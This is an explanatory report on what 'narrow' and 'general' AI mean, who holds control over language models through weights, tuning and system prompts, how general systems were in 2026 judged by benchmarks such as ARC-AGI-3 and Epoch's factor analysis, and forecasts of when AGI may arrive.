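# Narrow or General AI, and Who Controls It

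## What do "narrow", "general" and "control" mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do things that take thought when people do them. Most AI products do one job, such as playing chess, reading postcodes or finding tumours on a scan. But a single language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a letter, correct a computer program and explain a tax form. Advanced AI might remain a collection of limited systems or become generally intelligent, and in either case many people or very few might decide what it does.

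In this report, AI is narrow if it performs well on only a limited range of tasks, no matter how well it does them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the ability to do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg coined it again in 2001, without knowing of Gubrud, for a book that Ben Goertzel was editing. The term has never had one agreed meaning, and much of the difficulty comes from the phrase "or learn to do".

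### Range and performance

A system's range and its skill are separate measurements. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general even though they could barely stay coherent. People often conflate the two. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many who now speak of AGI really mean superintelligence, a machine well above the human level. Two people can then agree on what today's systems can do and still argue about whether AGI exists, because one means range and the other means skill.

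*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classifies AI systems separately by range and performance. Range is either narrow or general, where "general" means able to do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Performance has six levels, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises as no AI; "emerging", equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person; "competent", at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults; "expert", the 90th; "virtuoso", the 99th; and "superhuman", better than everyone. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is classed as virtuoso narrow AI. The chatbots of around 2024 are classed as emerging AGI, a level that only requires matching an unskilled person across a wide range of tasks.

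Range can also be a matter of degree. According to the survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the grid for treating range as yes-or-no and proposed five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. That seems right, since a system that handles every kind of office work and nothing else fits badly in either column.

### What the main definitions test

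*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) rejects AGI as a flawed concept but offers a useful way to sort its definitions. Some require that a machine can already do the tasks, while others require that it can learn them. A system that did most office work on its first day but never learned anything new would meet the first kind of definition but not the second.

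The best-known definition of general AI based on what a system can do is in the 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter provides no test for this, and does not list the work, explain how to count "most", or name a judge. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses even looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor economic value.

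Morris and colleagues' grid is also based mainly on what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. It uses percentiles instead of the word "outperform".

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went furthest in spelling out a test. An AGI, for them, can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results:

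- general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics
- reasoning about unfamiliar problems
- working memory, the storing of long-term memories, and their retrieval
- visual processing, auditory processing, and speed

Each ability is worth 10 percentage points, and only a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Many of the items are easy for people, such as recalling the gist of a story or the order of a short list after a delay. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

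Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. A system that retains nothing from one session to the next could still score 90% by earning full points for everything else. This makes the score a worse measure of distance from AGI, since the last ten points might be the hardest to win and the most important. The definition itself is unaffected, because 90% is still not AGI. Burnell and colleagues avoid the problem by not adding up scores. They propose to place a system on the human distribution for each of their own ten faculties separately, so that a weakness in one stays visible. Their list includes metacognition and social cognition but not mathematics. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.

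Both Hendrycks and colleagues and Morris and colleagues include learning, but as one item among many. Two older definitions put it at the centre.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that takes actions. An environment is anything that answers those actions with observations and a reward, so a game of chess is an environment and so is a coin-guessing game. They then turn the sentence into a formula:

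Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Υ(π) is the intelligence of agent π. E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10.

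Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a tiny total score under the formula because it earns a great deal of reward in one fairly complicated environment and next to none anywhere else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records how much reward each action earned after each observation, then takes the best-looking action nine times out of ten. The crude program will earn some reward in almost any environment with a pattern in it. The formula measures a mix of doing and learning. It scores only results, but the agent starts without knowing the rules and can't score well across many environments unless it can learn. The formula is also no use as a practical test, because no computer can calculate K exactly.

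Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that intelligence should not be measured by skill at particular tasks. A developer can reach any level of skill at a given task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so an observer can infer little about a machine from its skill. An observer can infer that a strong human chess player is good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, after allowing for what it knew at the start, how much practice it had and how far the new tasks differ from the practice. By this definition, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on tasks that neither could anticipate, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles meant to draw only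 on what humans are thought to know from birth, such as that objects persist, or how to count small numbers.

These definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It applied several families of definition to evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the approaches of Morris, Hendrycks and Chollet, and the economic definition gave no answer without data on whether the systems were replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the result is only a demonstration. It supports a stronger political point, which is that whoever sets the working definition also determines when a company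 can announce that it has reached AGI. OpenAI came close to making that announcement in September 2026, and investors, regulators and contracts may all depend on its timing.

### How a language model is made and served

Control over a language model depends on how developers build and run it. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start as random values. In the first and largest training run, a program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and has it predict each next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). The program compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the right word slightly more probable. Musser reports Agüera y Arcas's argument that predicting the next word well takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, which would explain how training on such a narrow task produces such a wide range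 of abilities.

The model produced by this run can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. The developer therefore tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of good answers and ratings that people or other models give to its own answers. Tuning changes the weights again, which changes the model's tone, what it refuses to do and the opinions it expresses. Some developers describe the behaviour they want in a model specification, which some of them call a constitution.

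The system prompt is added last and takes the least effort. It is text that the operator (the business running the service) places before every conversation, and the model treats it as instructions. An operator can rewrite it in minutes without changing the weights. Burnell and colleagues note that modern systems also come with tools and sometimes the ability to call other AI systems, and that how intelligent an evaluator judges a model to be depends on these additions.

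Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights secret and let customers send in questions over the internet. Others publish them, which makes the model open-weight, meaning anyone may download, run and retrain it. Training and running a model both take computing capacity, or compute. Training is a one-time cost for each model, but every answer adds to the cost of running it. According to OpenAI's *AI for human agency*, the typical heavy user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much compute as the typical user. A person with a copy of the weights but no data centre can therefore perhaps run a large model for a few people, but not for a country.

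### Four powers, and how many must agree

"Control" over an AI system covers at least four powers: setting the system's aims (through tuning, a specification or a system prompt), deciding who may use it, deciding what they may use it for, and switching it off or changing it.

When customers reach a model over the internet, the developer holds the weights and so begins with all four. It then shares parts of them with others. A business that builds on the model writes its own system prompt, and a user can ask for a different tone or slant. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes such an arrangement, with a default setting that is "quite constrained" and that users can easily change. But the developer decides how much businesses and users can change, and can later allow less.

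Control is more concentrated when fewer people have to agree before someone exercises these powers. That number can differ between powers. Suppose a single engineer can edit a chatbot's system prompt, but withdrawing the chatbot requires a board decision and selling it to a foreign army requires a government licence. Control over the chatbot's aims is then far more concentrated than control over its uses, and a single figure for the whole system would hide this difference.

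For an open-weight model, the count has to cover all the copies in use, and on that count control is dispersed. Anyone who has downloaded the model can retrain their own copy alone, but changing what the model does everywhere would require every holder to agree, and there may be thousands of them. Considering only one copy would give a count of one, the most concentrated result possible. The power to switch the model off is also dispersed, since each holder can stop their own copy but nobody can stop them all.

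Wide access to AI is different from dispersed control over it. A billion people may use a system even though only five people set its aims. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, draws the same distinction when he promises to give everyone access to AI and adds that democratic processes, "not just" AI labs, should settle the key decisions. OpenAI can supply access by selling subscriptions, but Altman names no procedure for settling the key decisions.

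### The four combinations

Range and concentration vary independently, as two narrow chess systems show. Control over Deep Blue was concentrated in IBM, which owned the machine, chose its opponents and retired it after it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish, a present-day chess program, is just as narrow and plays far better, but control over it is dispersed. Its code is free, and anyone with a laptop can run, alter or delete a copy without asking permission.

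If "general" refers only to range, GPT-2 shows that control of a general system can be either concentrated or dispersed. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, could continue a news story, answer questions and translate, though badly. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company held back the full weights because, as Altman recalls, it was unsure how releasing them would affect society. Control stayed concentrated for nine months, until OpenAI published the weights in November. Publishing them dispersed control without changing the model's range or skill.

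## How general are today's AI systems?

GPT-2 was general only because nobody had restricted it to one task. Its successors do many of the same tasks well, and in September 2026 two of the industry's best-known executives said AGI was here. The best systems can now do a very wide range of computer work, and one of them can learn an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person. But they still fail at a large share of office tasks, and it is still unclear how much training in one skill helps with another.

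### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Astra can write text and operate ordinary software, for instance to lay out a circuit board or fill in a draft tax return. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but that he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but none had come.

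Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared more bluntly that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Huang was also praising his own company's product, because OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips.

*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. The society, a body of researchers in the field, collected the tests that people have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 and compared them with Astra's published results. Nobody had tested Astra for some of the proposed abilities. The society also warns against pooling results from different systems. A company's systems may together do things that no single one can do. At about the time of the two men's claims, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes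 problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids, but an internal model more capable than Astra had produced it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called Huang's statement an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had earlier proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. Astra meets one or two of them, Marcus said, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Marcus was scoring his own test, but he had set the pass mark beforehand, which Brockman and Huang had not done.

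Earlier in 2026, Chen and colleagues argued in an essay in *Nature* that AI already had human-level intelligence. Their evidence included success on the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. *Nature* also printed a short reply. In the longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions. Developers can also train a model on the benchmark or on close copies of it, and the model may then do worse in settings that differ only slightly from the test.

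Their deeper objection is that correct answers don't show how a system reached them. In the 1960s, psychologists trained pigeons to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could do this even with photographs they had never seen, but nobody concluded that they reason abstractly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give a modern parallel, a comparison of how people and language models rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin, the people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models usually gave a firm verdict.

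This shows that a right answer is weak evidence of how a system reached it, but not that the system lacks general intelligence as defined in this report, which depends on what a system can do or learn to do. The objection matters more as a prediction that a system that has been matching patterns from its training will break down on something really new. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but the gain depends on how fast firms adopt the technology as well as on what it can do, and the estimate dates from 2025.

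### A test built from unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 directly tested the prediction about novelty. It is the third in the series of benchmarks that began with Chollet's puzzles, and it consists of small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, notice what changes, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels recombine the rules of earlier ones. *Schema* (2026), a paper on software agents that learn such games, reports that the set has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that only the organisers run, and 55 private ones for a competition.

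The score measures how efficiently a player learns and gives more weight to later levels. The organisers had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level they took the median number of actions among those who finished it. A model that needs more actions than this earns only a fraction of the credit, calculated by dividing the median by the model's number of actions and squaring the result. If the median is 40 actions and the model takes 80, it earns a quarter of the credit for that level.

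When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best AI systems scored below 1%, while people could solve every game, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This does not mean that a typical person gets a perfect score. OpenAI later estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

In September, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves.

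A language model has no memory between requests, so the harness has to send it any earlier information it needs. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model wrote. The second harness, called the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. When the history gets too long, the adapter summarises it, a step known as compaction.

OpenAI had described the effect five weeks before Astra's launch, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). At the time, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game almost from scratch each turn. With reasoning retained and compaction enabled, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to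 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Astra's score depended more on the harness than on the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Next Web also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, the improvement is still very large, from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

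The right score depends on the comparison. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to rank models from different companies because it gives them all the same interface, and says a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next. With the adapter, Astra at its maximum reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency, but says they did not.

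A system that could only repeat what it had seen would not learn hidden rules in fewer moves than people do, so the strong form of the pattern-matching objection is hard to defend. However, the score counts only moves, not money or computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

The score also shouldn't be read as a measure of generality. In December, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Tufa Labs had won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. The winning programs run offline and their code is open. The competition uses a different set of games, so this score can't be ranked against Astra's. But if a program entered for one competition can do this well, a high score doesn't require a system that can also do unrelated work, such as drafting contracts. Chollet's warning about built-in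 skill applies here. ARC Prize itself says that it is "not claiming" Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, which most real-world situations lack.

### One ability or many?

Any single test has this problem, so some researchers look at many tests together. If models that do well at mathematics also do well at programming and everything else, one underlying ability might explain all the scores. Researchers usually check this with principal component analysis.

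Suppose an analyst has a table of scores with one row for each model and one column for each test. She rescales each test so that its scores have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of how far apart the models are.) With three tests, the total variance is then 3. Next she gives each test a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores to get one number per model. She requires the squares of the weights to sum to 1, because otherwise she could inflate the variance just by choosing large weights. A computer finds the weights that give these numbers the largest possible variance.

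The resulting sum is the first principal component. Its variance, divided by the total variance, is the share of the differences between models that one number can capture. To find the second component, the analyst repeats the search among sums uncorrelated with the first, and so on until no variance is left.

Take three tests, and let every pair of them have a correlation of 0.68. No test stands out, so the weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The variance of the weighted sum is one third of the three variances plus the six cross terms:

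(3 + 6 × 0.68) / 3 = 1 + 2 × 0.68 = 2.36

The first component therefore captures 2.36 of 3, or about 79% of the variance. The other two share the remaining 21% equally.

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran this kind of analysis on real scores. It used benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from those of similar models. The first component captured about half of the variance. All the weights listed for it were positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark to 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions, as expected if the component reflects overall ability. This report calls this component the general capability factor.

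In a separate analysis, Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models. The median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same category, such as two programming tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different categories. (One passage of the write-up swaps the two numbers.) So a model's rank on a programming test predicts its rank on a mathematics test nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another programming test.

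The 79% from the worked example is consistent with Epoch's "about half". The share falls towards the correlation itself as tests are added, so twelve tests that all correlate at 0.68 would give about 71%. Epoch's two analyses also used different benchmarks and different statistics, and a median does not show that some pairs hardly correlate.

A bigger worry is that the general capability factor might partly reflect release dates and training budgets. Developers have been making models larger and better every year, so a model from 2019 will lose to a model from 2025 on almost any test. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary in children between five and fifteen because both grow with age. Epoch names the effect of time as a limitation and notes that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to show higher correlations.

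Epoch's post sets out two explanations for the factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers pay to improve them all at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

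Epoch leans towards the contingent explanation partly because of a weak second component, which was barely larger than the components it found in random data. Models that scored high on this component were good at computer tasks that take many steps, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models' excellence in that area did not make them excellent at advanced mathematics.

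That analysis predates Astra, but the results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* allow a rough check on newer models. If one ability determined all the scores, most of them should have risen by similar amounts from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

| Test, as OpenAI reports it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| Reading printed string-quartet scores (1 is perfect) | 0.19 | 0.84 |
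| AutomationBench, professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| HealthBench Professional | 60.5% | 63.4% |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| LifeSciBench | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite | 60.9 | 61.2 |

All the scores rose, which fits both explanations, but the gains were very uneven, which fits the contingent one better. Percentage points on different tests aren't directly comparable, and some of the flat results may come from tests where scores were already near the maximum. Even so, it would be odd for a single deep ability to greatly improve the reading of sheet music and leave results in the life sciences little changed. Astra's launch set off the AGI claims, but the model trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 65.7 in the same table, on the composite index, the broadest measure Astra's developer reported.

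### Does training in one domain help in another?

Experiments can separate the two explanations better than correlations can. An experimenter trains a model in one domain and then tests it in others. The relevant training method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In the deep world, gains in the training domain should spread to the others.

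Gains from reinforcement learning mostly carry over only to tasks similar to the training tasks. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared open-weight models before and after reinforcement learning, and also trained their own models on single domains. The gains were large on tasks like the training tasks but inconsistent elsewhere, and they could disappear in domains that required a different pattern of reasoning. Xi and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in agents, which act over many steps. Training carried over well to harder or easier tasks in the same environment, but less well to unfamiliar environments.

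Mehta and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result. After they trained a model on customer-support work in Corecraft, a simulated company, its scores also rose on several outside tests. Those tests also involve calling software tools, so they are fairly similar to the training. The researchers work for a company that sells such training environments, and customers will pay more for an environment that also improves a model's performance on other tasks.

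None of this rules out a deep ability that comes from the first, much larger training run. Epoch argues for one by pointing out that language models trained only to predict text from the web overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. Perhaps the first run produces real breadth and later training adds skills more or less one at a time. Brockman offers an anecdote on the other side. He says that many of the detailed instructions OpenAI's staff wrote to show earlier models how to do things at the company now make Astra's work worse, because it finds better ways without them.

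If the contingent explanation is mostly right, systems can still become more general, but developers need data, training environments and compute for each gain. Epoch expects broad progress only as long as investment continues. If the deep explanation is right, systems can become more general with far fewer of these resources.

### Where the best systems fail

The limits of today's systems are clearest in computer work, because developers have tried hardest to improve it. OSWorld 2.0 is a benchmark in which a model operates a computer to complete everyday tasks. Astra scored 72.6%, taking roughly 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI. The score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks, so it overstates how often Astra finishes one. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, as the table shows. That was the best result OpenAI listed and more than double Sol's, but it is still too low for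 an employer to accept from a clerk.

AI agents seem to fail at a different point in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two projects is a very small sample, and stronger models have appeared since.

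Mathematics is at the other extreme. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He developed the proof with an internal version of Claude. Volunteers and two organisations behind Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof step by step, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal version is about 17 million lines long. Alpöge chose the direction of the work, and he says Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

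Elon Musk took the proof as a sign that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere, even with billions of hours of recorded driving to learn from. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also reports two fair objections to LeCun's argument: the teenager has had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, and driverless taxis already carry passengers. Robots are improving too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that a Google DeepMind robot sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate.

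Driving is also partly a physical skill, and AGI in this report's sense covers only cognitive tasks. But LeCun's example shows that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. One likely reason is that some tasks are easier for a computer to check than others. A computer can verify a proof, so a developer can generate practice problems and correct the answers automatically. Writing a program that recognises a good research idea is much harder.

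Learning on the job is the ability that matters most for the phrase "or learn to do". Since GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory, developers have found a workaround that does surprisingly well, in which the model writes notes and rereads them later while its weights stay the same. Astra can keep notes through a long programming job and search earlier parts of its record, in a feature that OpenAI still called experimental at launch.

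Stratechery's interviewer asked Brockman whether this was enough, or whether AGI needed a model that learns continuously. Brockman said the important thing is that the system adapts to the person using it, and that whether its memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad is a detail. He is right if AGI is defined by results. Notes work well for facts and procedures, such as which customers pay late or how a company names its files. It is less clear that they can hold what an experienced nurse or editor has learned over years and could not write down. ARC-AGI-3 measures learning within a single game, and an OSWorld task takes Astra well under an hour, so neither benchmark runs long enough to test this.

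## How likely is general intelligence, and when?

Most forecasters think general AI will probably arrive this century, but their dates differ by more than twenty years. In November 2026 a small research group gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The typical member of a larger expert panel expects something similar around 2050, if it comes before 2100. The early dates extrapolate a real trend, but it comes mostly from tasks that a computer can mark, and results from other kinds of work are much weaker.

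### The forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The institute counted a system as AGI only if it is on sale, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If they do, the median forecast is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

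Multiplying an 80% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 by a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, gives a roughly 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

These results are only approximate, because the two medians may belong to different people. Suppose three panelists put the chance of arrival before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of arrival by 2050, if it happens before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%. Multiplying the medians gives 40%. But the panelists' own chances for 2050 are 19%, 40% and 27%, so the median is 27%. Multiplying medians works if the people most confident of arrival also expect it soonest, which seems likely but isn't certain. A median also hides a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts made up about half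 of the total variation in the panel's forecasts.

The question also asks panelists to predict a future vote. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks her colleagues will deny for a decade that it has arrived, should answer 2055. Readers' comments on *Introducing LEAP* show that the Forecasting Research Institute has already corrected how it reported an earlier question of this kind.

AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, asks about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" is AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. In autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance of reaching the first by 2047 and the second by 2116. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so most of the 69-year gap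 probably comes from the wording.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of runaway progress. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This means, roughly, that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI. Their biggest reason was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that the dates should move earlier but thought the group had moved them too far.

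| Source | Date and respondents | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026, AI experts | Most of the panel agrees AGI exists | 80% before 2100; median year 2050 | The year assumes arrival before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026, superforecasters | Same | 80% before 2100; median year 2047 | Same |
| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023, 2,778 researchers | AI does every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
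| AI Impacts | Same | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 | Same |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026, the group's own members | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | Same | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | Same |
| Zvi | November 2026, one writer | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated |

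Developers have also set thresholds without dates. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

### METR's time horizon

Many of the early forecasts draw on a measurement by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR collects software tasks, has skilled people do them, and uses the time they take as its measure of difficulty. The original study ranged from single steps of 1 to 30 seconds up to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. A model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its results, which amounts to this:

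odds of success = (h / t)^b

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 and the model succeeds half the time, so h is its 50% time horizon. Both t and h measure how long a person takes, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

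The horizon at 80% success is much shorter than at 50%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's first figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% success rate means odds of 4, so (137 / 25)^b = 4, where b is the slope of the curve, about 0.8. That slope is shallow, so a task has to be far shorter before the model becomes reliable at it. The same curve puts GPT-5's horizon at 99% success at about half a minute. That is too far to extrapolate with confidence, but it shows why an employer who needs the work to be right nearly every time may get little use from a model with a two-hour horizon at 50%.

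The 50% horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To estimate the horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The set also has few very long tasks, and METR often guessed how long those would take humans, according to Ajeya Cotra of METR in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). For these reasons, METR treated values above 16 hours as unreliable. It added longer tasks in November.

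Even so, the noise matters less to a forecast than the doubling time. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 7.4 doublings from 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model reaches year-long tasks in summer 2028. Starting from 5 hours delays this only to the end of 2028, and starting from 66 hours brings it forward only to autumn 2027. But Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave a historical doubling time of about 210 days, which would put the date in spring 2030.

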